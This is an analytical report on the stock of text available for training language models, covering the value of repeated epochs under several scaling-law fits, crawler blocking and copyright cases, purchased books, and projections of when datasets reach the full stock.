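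Take a dataset of 1 trillion distinct tokens. After 4 epochs, $R$ is 3 and

$$D' = 1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.7 \text{ trillion}$$

The model has processed 4 trillion tokens and learned about as much as it would have from 3.7 trillion fresh ones. After 16 epochs, $R$ is 15 and $D'$ is about 10.6 trillion, so a repeated token is worth 64% of a fresh one on average. $D'$ cannot exceed 16.4 trillion, however long training continues.

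Villalobos and colleagues took a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times from this work. The two ends seem to come from two versions of the fit. In the main version, both repeated text and surplus parameters lose value, and $R^{*}$ is 15.4. In the other, only repeated text loses value, and $R^{*}$ is 2.9, though this version fits the runs less well. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper end to 5 because a gain of 15 would need an impractical number of passes over the text. The formula gives about 38, so most of the compute would go into text the model had largely learned already. A gain of 5 takes between five and six passes, which is still more than the one to four that developers typically use.

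### Multiplying through

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range for the usable share is 20% and the middle of the range for reuse is about 3.9. Together with the raw stock, they give

$$510 \times 0.20 \times 3.9 \approx 400 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

This is somewhat above the headline figure of 300 trillion, which would require a reuse gain of about 3. Villalobos and colleagues also give an effective stock of 400 trillion for 2028, when they expect a single training run to use all of it. At 5% growth a year, 300 trillion tokens in 2024 would become about 365 trillion by then, so the two published figures are roughly compatible. In either case, only about 100 trillion of the estimated tokens are distinct, and the remainder reflects the value of repeating them.

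Most of the uncertainty comes from the raw stock. If the errors in the three factors are independent and log-normal, the raw stock accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance, the usable share for about a fifth, and reuse for less than 3%. Reuse contributes little because its assumed range is narrow, though later experiments suggest it should be wider.

### Later measurements of reuse

*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to 500 new runs and found a much smaller $R^{*}$ of 4.4 for ordinary models. It also tested sparse training, which sets a large share of the parameters to zero and regularly changes which ones are zero. With half of the parameters at zero, $R^{*}$ rose to about 6.9. The entries below are effective dataset sizes, calculated from the formula and given as multiples of the distinct text.

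| Fit | $R^{*}$ | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, main version | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Same runs, only repeated text loses value | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, ordinary models | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, half of parameters at zero | 6.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

The fits differ by less than a third at 4 epochs and by almost a factor of three at 16. With the newer value for ordinary models, a gain of 5 would take between 11 and 12 epochs, and no amount of training could raise the gain above 5.4.

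All of these fits share a weakness, which is that the formula can never show harm from repetition. In practice, a model that processes the same text too often starts to overfit, which means that it memorises the training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and removed such runs before fitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count repeated tokens as fresh and add a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is

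$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the text. This fits better than the 2023 formula, even on the 2023 runs.

They also tested the model size and number of epochs calculated from each formula. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gives 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while theirs gives 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one (lower is better).

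In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text without fitting a formula for it. For each model size, they trained on increasing amounts of fresh text, then looked up how much fresh text would match each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. After that the value fell, most quickly for models trained on few tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the runs they could check, the model ended up worse than if training had stopped after the first epoch.

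They summarise the results by the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

Here $D$ counts all tokens processed, including repeats. In their measurements, $R_c$ is four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten epochs at 300. If each repeat is worth half as much as fresh text, five epochs are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 passes over fresh text, and ten epochs are worth 5.5. The range of 3 to 5 that Villalobos and colleagues chose is therefore fairly well supported, though a gain of about 3 applies to compute-optimal training and a gain of 5 requires heavy overtraining.

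Epoch counts also leave out how a developer arranges the repeats. Chai and Xiong found that going through one part of the dataset several times before moving on to the next produced much worse models than spreading the repeats throughout training. Concentrating the repeats on a few documents also made models worse, and more predictable text lost value faster with repetition.

### Getting more from scarce text

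Several groups have looked for training methods that make repetition more useful. Many of these are forms of regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training text. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model of 257 million parameters repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Tuning the training settings, with much stronger weight decay, lowered the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 3.88 to 3.42. This reduced its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, by 37%. Also training the model to predict text with some of the earlier tokens randomly hidden gave a smaller further gain.

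In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models overfit in different ways, so averaging cancels some of the errors. But an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to train and run as one of them.

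The largest claims about reusing text concern diffusion language models. An ordinary ("autoregressive") model predicts each token from those before it, while a diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, so it has different tokens to predict on each pass over the text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models do better than ordinary ones when text is scarce. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) find that diffusion models need two to five times more text than ordinary ones in a single pass, but can be trained for far more passes. From 21,345 training runs, they project that a model of 10 billion parameters could train on the same 1 trillion tokens about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise.

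That projection is an extrapolation, and it marks the point where repetition becomes harmful rather than the point where it stops being worth the cost. The run would take about 6.6e25 FLOP, enough to train an ordinary compute-optimal model on 15 trillion fresh tokens. Xu and colleagues also found that much of the reported advantage came from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. With standard weight decay, their diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay the figures were 3.48 and 3.42. (The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two may be equally good.)

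| Method | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Lovelace and colleagues) | 15 million to 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion | Overfitting penalty about 70% smaller |
| Hidden input tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million | Equal to about 1.3 times as much distinct text |
| Tuned settings and ensembles (Baron and colleagues) | 30 to 398 million | 100 million | Loss from 3.35 to under 3.20, with ten times the compute |
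| Sparse training (Wu and colleagues) | Up to 1.9 billion | 520 million to 2.6 billion | $R^{*}$ from 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Diffusion, both kinds strongly regularised (Xu and colleagues) | 140 to 664 million | 100 million | About none |

These studies disagree about what a developer with a fixed dataset and growing compute should do. Lovelace and colleagues advise a larger model and fewer epochs beyond a certain compute budget. Chai and Xiong would increase model size and epochs together up to about five epochs, after which their fit predicts that more compute makes the model worse. Baron and colleagues think this reversal comes from keeping training settings fixed as models grow. When they adjusted weight decay and the learning rate (the size of each training step) and added ensembles, the loss kept falling with more compute. Their explanation seems the most likely, since they reproduced the reversal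 with the older recipe and then removed it, though only on 100 million tokens.

### From small runs to the largest models

Most of the newer experiments on repetition used at most 6 billion distinct tokens, and Chai and Xiong's largest repeated runs used about 54 billion. The effective stock contains about 100 trillion, almost 2,000 times as many as those largest runs. The small experiments may still be relevant despite their size. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of repeats and the distinct tokens per parameter, and that model size had almost no separate effect between 23 and 361 million parameters. If that holds for larger models, a small run is a fair guide to a large one with the same ratio of distinct tokens to parameters.

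Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a run using the whole stock would take about 5e28 FLOP and process 400 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule means about 21 trillion parameters. With 100 trillion distinct tokens, that is about 5 distinct tokens per parameter. The largest model of Xu and colleagues had 0.07, and that of Baron and colleagues had 0.25. Both groups were therefore studying models with far more parameters than distinct tokens, where overfitting is worst and regularisation can help most.

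Their results suggest that the gains would shrink at the frontier. Hiding input tokens lowered the loss by about 0.03 for the model with 0.07 tokens per parameter, but by only 0.006 for the smallest model, which had 1.4. The rule that Baron and colleagues fitted for the best weight decay also suggests smaller gains, since the recommended strength falls by about two-thirds if model and dataset both grow tenfold. These experiments probably don't justify multiplying the effective stock by 1.3 or more.

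The evidence on repetition itself is better. Chai and Xiong trained some models for 4 epochs at 20 tokens processed per parameter, which is close to the frontier ratio. Repeated tokens in those runs were worth a little over half as much as fresh ones, so four passes over a text were worth roughly as much as one pass over 2.5 to 3 times as much fresh text. The largest direct comparison comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens for four epochs. Its loss was 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. By their fitted formula, that increase in loss corresponds to training on about 17% less fresh text, so the four passes were worth about 3.3 times as much fresh text as one. Chai and Xiong also found that larger models lose less from repetition when the tokens processed per parameter stay the same, which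 could explain why this estimate is higher than theirs.

There is little evidence from still larger models. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, kept improving through 4.25 epochs, but its developers trained no comparison model on fresh text. Penedo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that even a few duplicates could disproportionately harm a 175-billion-parameter model, but that work repeated a small part of the dataset many times rather than all of it four times.

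A reuse gain of about 3 therefore seems reasonable for compute-optimal training. With that gain, the effective stock is 140 to 300 trillion tokens if the usable share of the text is between 9%, the yield of RefinedWeb, and 20%, the middle value of Villalobos and colleagues. This estimate covers the lower half of the published interval and does not include any correction to the page count.

### Why the quality cutoff depends on compute

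The share of web text worth training on depends on how much text a developer needs, although all of these calculations treat it as fixed. A developer with little compute can train on only the best text. With more compute, the developer runs out of the best text and must either repeat it or add text of the next grade down. Each repeat helps less than the last, so at some point fresh text of lower quality becomes the better choice.

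Suppose, for illustration, that 20 trillion tokens are excellent and another 80 trillion are ordinary, worth half as much per token. After $R$ repeats, another pass over the excellent text is worth $e^{-R/R^{*}}$ times as much as the first. With $R^{*} = 4.4$, that value falls to about half after three repeats, which matches fresh ordinary text. A developer should therefore use only the excellent text for about four passes, or 80 trillion tokens, before adding ordinary text.

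Compute-optimal training on 80 trillion tokens takes about 1.9e27 FLOP. For any smaller run, the high-quality stock is the 20 trillion tokens of excellent text, and for a much larger run it is all 100 trillion. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, at 5e26 FLOP, would need about two passes over the excellent text and none of the ordinary text. This threshold of 1.9e27 FLOP depends heavily on how fast repeated text loses value. With the 2023 value of 15.4 for $R^{*}$, ordinary text becomes worthwhile only after nearly twelve passes, at about 1.6e28 FLOP.

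Experiments support the basic trade-off between quality and repetition, although real text comes in more than two grades and a mixture can teach a model things that the best text alone leaves out. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, and compared one pass over unfiltered text with repeated passes over a selection. Keeping the quarter of the text that most resembled Wikipedia and going through it almost twice gave better results on language tasks. Strict deduplication, which left 21 billion tokens for four passes, did not help. Filtering was more useful on a noisier dataset, where the discarded text was worse. The researchers held compute constant, so the experiment doesn't show how the best cutoff changes with compute.

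This makes it hard to apply the usable share found in one experiment to another. Marion and colleagues trained all their 124-million-parameter models on a total of 33 billion tokens, however much text they had removed. A model trained on half of the 7.6 billion tokens went through its text about 9 times, and one trained on a tenth went through it about 44 times. The poor results for the smallest selections therefore reflect repetition as well as quality, and a stricter cutoff might have worked best in a shorter training run.

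Overtraining also affects the quality cutoff. The models of Marion and colleagues processed about 270 tokens per parameter, and Chai and Xiong found that such models tolerate around ten epochs, about twice as many as compute-optimal ones. The developer of a small, heavily overtrained model can therefore be stricter about quality than the developer of a large model trained on the same number of tokens. This difference in cutoff helps explain why Villalobos and colleagues count a fifth of the web as usable while Huang and colleagues consider most web text unfit for the best models.

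## How much of the text can developers obtain?

The estimates so far count text whether or not developers can obtain it. Website owners can block crawlers, courts can hold companies liable for copying, and platforms can keep their users' posts behind a login. Oil and mining companies, by contrast, count as reserves only the part of a resource that they can recover at a profit. Villalobos and colleagues did not subtract text that developers can't obtain when they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

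### Rules for crawlers

A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's training-data crawler GPTBot, which parts of the site to stay out of. The file is only a request, so it works only if the crawler's operator honours it. Owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service. Such terms can be more precise than robots.txt, and a court may enforce them as a contract, but most crawlers ignore them.

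In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited both kinds of rules for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that studies where training data comes from. They examined about 14,000 web domains behind three open training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined the 2,000 domains that contributed the most tokens to each dataset (3,950 after removing overlaps) with 10,000 random domains from the 10 million that all three datasets share. They used copies saved by the Internet Archive to reconstruct each site's rules month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They weighted domains by tokens, so sites with more text counted for more.

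In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from domains whose robots.txt fully excluded an AI crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%. The increase began right after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that site owners can list in robots.txt to keep their pages out of training for Google's Gemini models.

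These shares overstate the loss to any one developer, because a domain counts as restricted if it excludes just one of several crawlers, including those of Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. On the largest domains in C4, the rules excluded OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl from 13.3%, Google's AI training from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. Many owners probably hadn't heard of the lesser-known crawlers. On the other hand, the audit left out sites that close only some of their pages.

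Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did, covering 45% to 55% of all tokens in the three datasets. This estimate is much less certain than the one for robots.txt. For RefinedWeb, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 83%. The two kinds of rules also often contradict each other, since many sites forbid crawling in their terms but have no robots.txt file that forbids it.

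Losing 5% to 7% of the effective stock would remove 15 to 21 trillion tokens, which is much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Obeying the terms of service would remove about half of the stock. Robots.txt could also block a larger share of good text than of all text, because blocking is most common on the largest domains, which include many news sites and encyclopedias.

### Blocking in 2025 and 2026

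Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt rules would close off another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025. Later surveys cannot test this forecast directly because they count websites, not tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, collected in September 2025. GPTBot was the most widely blocked AI crawler, and more popular sites blocked it more often. A year later, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported on a survey of 11,100 popular sites. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has published a figure for its own customers, and IT-Administrator's *Sichtbar bleiben, KI-Training verweigern* ("Stay visible, refuse AI training") repeats it.

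| Source | Date | Sample | Share that blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top million sites | 10.6% (GPTBot), 9.5% (Common Crawl) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Top thousand sites | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% (GPTBot) |
| Zyte | September 2026 | 11,100 popular sites | 12.7% (any AI crawler, by name) |
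| Zyte | September 2026 | Newspapers in that sample | 64% (any AI crawler, by name) |
| IT-Administrator | September 2026 | Cloudflare's customers | 17% (AI training, by any method) |

The 40% in Zyte's title is less reliable than the figures in the table. It adds the 27.2% of sites that block all crawlers with a general rule, often perhaps an old setting unrelated to AI. Such a rule would normally block Google's search crawler too, yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of sites did so. The samples differ, and some sites may make an exception for Google, but this hardly explains so large a gap. Zyte also sells tools for collecting web data, including from sites that try to prevent it.

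Blocking is most common among publishers of reliable news. In the survey by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 55.4% of outlets rated highly factual by a media-rating site excluded GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about three-quarters of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with fewer than one in ten of the top retail sites. Reputable news sites also kept adding crawlers to their exclusion lists between September 2023 and May 2025, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), and some refuse the crawlers' requests outright.

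Cloudflare can refuse such requests for its customers. It identifies crawlers and blocks them before they reach the website, so the owner does not have to rely on the crawler's operator to comply. According to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, an article by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear on the company's blog, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025.

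This method works badly against dual-purpose crawlers. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler to collect pages for both search and AI training, so blocking it also blocks search, which fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's customers want to do. In *Have it both ways* (2026), Cloudflare announced a setting that rejects the separate training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but lets the three dual-purpose crawlers in, with a request in robots.txt not to train on what they collect. Rijo (2026) points out in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that these crawlers still download the page, so the owner has to trust the company not to train on it. Microsoft plans to honour the robots.txt request from early 2027.

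Some developers can obtain more of the web than others. Weiss and colleagues claim that Google can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies because of its dual-purpose crawler. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells controls over crawlers, but it is plausible that Google has greater access.

### Is blocked text lost?

Blocking mostly affects text that crawlers have not yet collected. The three datasets in the 2024 audit come from crawls that ended before August 2023, when OpenAI announced that website owners could opt out of its crawler. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, RefinedWeb from crawls up to February 2023 and Dolma from crawls up to June 2023. Nearly all of the tokens that Longpre and colleagues count as newly restricted are therefore already in datasets that anyone can download.

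Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages selected from Common Crawl. In a sample of its pages from the million most visited sites, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had since barred Common Crawl from those pages. A developer who follows the current rules for new crawls can still train on the old copies, unless a court or the developer's own policy forbids it.

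If the indexed web grows by 5% a year, the middle of the range that Villalobos and colleagues chose, people add about 25 trillion tokens annually. Blocking 7% of that would withhold roughly 1.8 trillion tokens a year, and blocking 17% would withhold roughly 4.3 trillion. Both amounts are less than 1% of the raw stock, so such losses would take many years to have much effect on the total.

The effect of blocking on the kind of text available is easier to see. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from hyperpartisan outlets rose. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no general decline in quality. The share of FineWeb that a scoring model rated as educational grew from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Blocking seems to reduce developers' access to recent, reliable news more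 than their access to good text in general.

### Books and the courts

Developers can also buy text, and books are the clearest case because US courts have ruled on them. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books") describes Judge William Alsup's June 2025 decision in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic. He ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He considered training "transformative", meaning that it uses the books for a new purpose, and compared it to teaching students to write. Fair use also covered scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but not the 7 million pirated copies it had downloaded earlier.

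Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated copies for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement in a US copyright case, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement comes to about $3,000 per work. It covers only about half a million works because many of the downloaded files were duplicates or did not qualify. It binds only the parties, so it sets no legal precedent for other developers.

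The same court reached a less sweeping decision in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June 2025. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not presented evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Other courts need not follow either decision, since both came from trial judges, and new cases raise different questions. In July 2026, Hachette, Elsevier and others sued Google for training Gemini on books that they had allowed it to use only for limited purposes such as Google Books.

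For now, then, buying and scanning books is a reasonably safe way for a developer in the United States to obtain them. Anthropic began doing this in early 2024 under the name Project Panama, and spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of printed books. A supplier's proposal mentions 500,000 to 2 million books in about six months. Workers cut off the spines so that fast scanners could take the loose pages, then sent the paper for recycling. Recycling the paper also helps legally, because the scan replaces the printed copy instead of adding another.

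Other companies appear to be doing the same. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that AI companies were buying used books in bulk through ISBNdb, a book database company, in orders of 1,000 to 1 million books. The buyers had no preference for subject or author and cared little about price. One bookseller's sales rose from about 20 books a week to hundreds. ISBNdb advertises that books printed before 2022 are free of AI-generated text, which the Chinese news site TMTPost (钛媒体) thinks is the main attraction. The buyers are anonymous, so the total number of books they have bought is unknown.

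### What purchased and open text would add

If bought books are as long as the volumes in *Institutional Books 1.0*, an order of 1 million contains about 0.25 trillion tokens, and the 2 million books in the supplier's proposal contain about 0.5 trillion. Ordinary commercial books are probably shorter. ISBNdb's catalogue lists 111 million titles, which would come to about 27 trillion tokens, but the amount of distinct text must be well below that because many works appear in several editions.

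Even half of that amount would add substantially to the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the indexed web, and it would be affordable. An executive at Packt, a publisher of technical books, told reporters that AI companies offer about $10 a book for a permanent training licence, a price he called completely unattractive. At that price, the 4 million books needed for 1 trillion tokens would cost about $40 million, compared with about $12 billion at the $3,000 per work of the Anthropic settlement. The difference gives developers a strong reason to buy licences, though finding millions of different books is harder than paying for them.

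Licensed news archives are more expensive to negotiate and add less text. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most of them tailored to the publisher, but give no prices. The number of tokens is also mostly undisclosed, but it can be roughly estimated. The *New York Times* articles that van den Bosch and colleagues used average about 1,050 tokens each. At that length, an archive of 10 million articles would have about 10 billion tokens, and 50 such archives would have about 0.5 trillion.

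These agreements must therefore be valuable more for the quality and freshness of the text, or for the right to show it to users, than for its volume. Some also give one developer an advantage over the others. *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers but exclude its competitors'.

Openly licensed and public domain collections avoid most of these legal questions, but they are small. The Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released in 2025, has 8 terabytes of text and code, or very roughly 2 trillion tokens at 4 bytes a token. Its developers used it to train 7-billion-parameter models that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which shows that open text alone is enough to train a useful model. The largest recent models use at least ten times as many tokens as the Common Pile contains.

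| Source | Size | Approximate tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutional Books 1.0* | 983,004 volumes | 0.24 trillion | Public domain works |
| The Common Pile | 8 terabytes | 2 trillion | Open licences, no fee |
| Project Panama, supplier's proposal | 0.5 to 2 million books | 0.1 to 0.5 trillion | Tens of millions of dollars for the whole project |
| Every title in ISBNdb's catalogue | 111 million titles | At most 27 trillion | $1.1 billion at $10 a title |
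| 50 news archives (illustration) | 500 million articles | 0.5 trillion | Mostly undisclosed |

### Private messages and closed platforms

Closed platforms and messaging apps may hold several times as much text as the indexed web, but forecasts of usable text rarely include it. The obstacles to using it are more serious than those for books. Developers can buy and scan books, but they would have to ask each person in a private conversation for permission, because those people never agreed to publish it. Models can also memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to strangers, so training on messages could expose private details.

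Some text is unavailable even to the company that runs the service. WhatsApp, for example, encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. Where a company can read its users' posts, it has little reason to share them with competitors, so the text is available to one developer at most. A total for all platforms would therefore overstate how much text a single training run could use.

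Conversations with chatbots are a partial exception, since the developer already holds them. They can also contain text from sites that block training crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that a site may block GPTBot but allow the separate crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users. If the developer then trains on those users' conversations, the training data may include passages from the site.

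### Scarcity in one language

A global total is also a poor guide to how much text is available in any particular language. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. Much of what people write in Chinese is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share their data with outside developers.

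If 1.3% of the indexed web is Chinese text, that is about 6.6 trillion tokens. If a fifth of it is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 4 trillion tokens. Compute-optimal training on that much text takes about 5e24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A developer training only on Chinese web text would therefore have run out of data several years ago, even though much of the worldwide stock is still unused.

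The 1.3% figure is a weak basis for this calculation because it comes from W3Techs, which counts websites by language. A few large Chinese sites may hold as much text as thousands of small English ones. If the true share of text were five times higher, the effective stock would be 20 trillion tokens and would support a run of about 1.2e26 FLOP, still only a quarter of the largest run.

Chinese developers train on several languages, and much of what a model learns from English carries over to Chinese. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than either estimate of the stock of Chinese text. The shortage of Chinese text probably matters most for knowledge that people rarely write about in other languages, such as local law, history and everyday usage.

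The Chinese government and Chinese companies are trying to increase the supply. In June 2026 the National Data Administration presented a plan to build validated training datasets for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance by 2028. In August 2026, 证券时报's *AI语料短缺瓶颈凸显 数据基建新机遇有望释放* ("AI text shortage becomes a visible bottleneck") cited unnamed people close to publishers and picture agencies who said that AI companies in China had started to buy datasets from those businesses. But some Chinese publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work.

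## How long does a stock last?

To estimate how long a stock will last, forecasters need to know how much of it people use now and how fast that use will grow. The standard formulas come from work on minerals and fuels, and they need some changes for text because training on text does not use it up.

### Materials that people use up

The static measure divides a stock by its present use. If $R$ is the amount left and $P$ is the amount extracted each year, the static life is $R/P$ years. A metal with 500 million tonnes left and 10 million tonnes mined a year has a static life of 50 years.

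The dynamic measure lets use grow. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, derives it by assuming that use grows at a constant rate $g$, so that people extract $Pe^{gt}$ a year after $t$ years. The total extracted by year $T$ is

$$\int_0^T P e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{P}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right)$$

Setting this total equal to $R$ and solving for $T$ gives the dynamic life:

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gR}{P}\right)$$

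For a metal with a static life of 50 years and growth of 3% a year, this is ln(2.5)/0.03, or about 30 years.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, used both measures. The world had about 775 million tonnes of known chromium reserves and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year, which gives a static life of about 420 years. With mining growing 2.6% a year, the dynamic life was 95 years. Five times the reserves would have raised it to 154 years. At a growth rate $g$, multiplying a stock by five adds roughly ln(5)/$g$ years, whatever its original size.

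The formula assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate until the last tonne is gone and then drops to zero. Bartlett warned that real production would not behave like this and that his results were not predictions. *The Limits to Growth* also reports a fuller simulation, in which rising costs made buyers use less of a metal and switch to others. In that simulation, a metal with a static life of 400 years lasted 125 years, and doubling its reserves added only 20 more.

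### Text that remains after use

For text, the static measure is the effective stock $S$ divided by the size $D$ of the largest training dataset. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio was 300/15 = 20. The largest dataset could therefore grow 20-fold before it equalled the stock. The ratio isn't a number of years, because datasets that stayed at 15 trillion tokens would never exhaust the stock. It falls quickly as datasets grow. For Alibaba's Qwen3, released a year later, Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of about 8.

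The dynamic measure is the time until the largest dataset equals the stock. If datasets grow by a factor $G$ each year, then $D \times G^T = S$, and

$$T = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln G}$$

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 20-fold growth from Llama 3's dataset would take ln(20)/ln(2.4), or about 3.4 years, and the stock would be fully used in September 2027.

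The formula for minerals adds up everything ever extracted, while the formula for text counts only the largest single dataset. With a ratio of 50 and slow growth of 3% a year, a metal would last about 30 years and text 132 years. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the difference almost disappears. If each year's largest dataset used up its text, starting from 15 trillion tokens a year, the stock would last 3.3 years instead of 3.4, because most of the total use would come in the last year or so.

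Because data use grows so fast, even large errors in the estimated stock change the date of full use by only a few years. A stock ten times as large would last ln(10)/ln(2.4), or about 2.6, years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that including text from closed platforms and private messages, which could bring the total raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, would delay full use by only about a year and a half.

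The stock may also grow while datasets catch up with it. If it grows by a fraction $s$ each year, the formula becomes

$$T = \frac{\ln(S/D)}{\ln G - \ln(1+s)}$$

If the stock grows by 5% a year, the estimate increases by about ten weeks. The table shows how the date shifts when only one assumption changes. The range for dataset growth is the 95% interval in the 2024 study, and the figure of 3.7 comes from Epoch AI's later data on language models.

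| Assumption changed | Years from April 2024 | Full-use date |
|---|---|---|
| None (300 trillion tokens, 15 trillion used, 2.4-fold growth) | 3.4 | September 2027 |
| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 2.2 | June 2026 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.8 | February 2029 |
| Largest dataset of 10 trillion tokens | 3.9 | March 2028 |
| Datasets grow 1.9-fold a year | 4.8 | February 2029 |
| Datasets grow 3.0-fold a year | 2.7 | January 2027 |
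| Datasets grow 3.7-fold a year | 2.3 | August 2026 |
| Stock grows 5% a year | 3.6 | December 2027 |
| Stock grows 10% a year | 3.8 | February 2028 |

Better training methods could delay full use of the stock more than new writing could. Getting more out of each token has the same effect as enlarging the stock. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, partly because of more efficient use of data, though they don't know how large that part is. If half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from data efficiency, the stock would effectively grow about 1.6-fold a year, and full use would take 7.2 years instead of 3.4. If data efficiency improved as fast as datasets grew, developers would never reach full use.

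The comparison also sets dataset size, which counts only distinct tokens, against an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens that includes repeated passes over about 100 trillion distinct ones. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's size, a single dataset would contain all the distinct usable text by about June 2026, so a developer would run out of new text 15 months before the calculated full-use date.

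### The 2024 projection

Villalobos and colleagues used the same basic comparison, but with probability distributions instead of single numbers and with two different forecasts of dataset size.

One forecast extends the historical trend. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size over time for about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which is the 2.4-fold growth used above. The projection starts in 2024 at about 10 trillion tokens, a typical size for the largest datasets at the time. If the stock grows by 5% a year, datasets would match its size after about 4.1 years, in 2028. By the end of the decade, they would exceed 1,000 trillion tokens if the trend continued.

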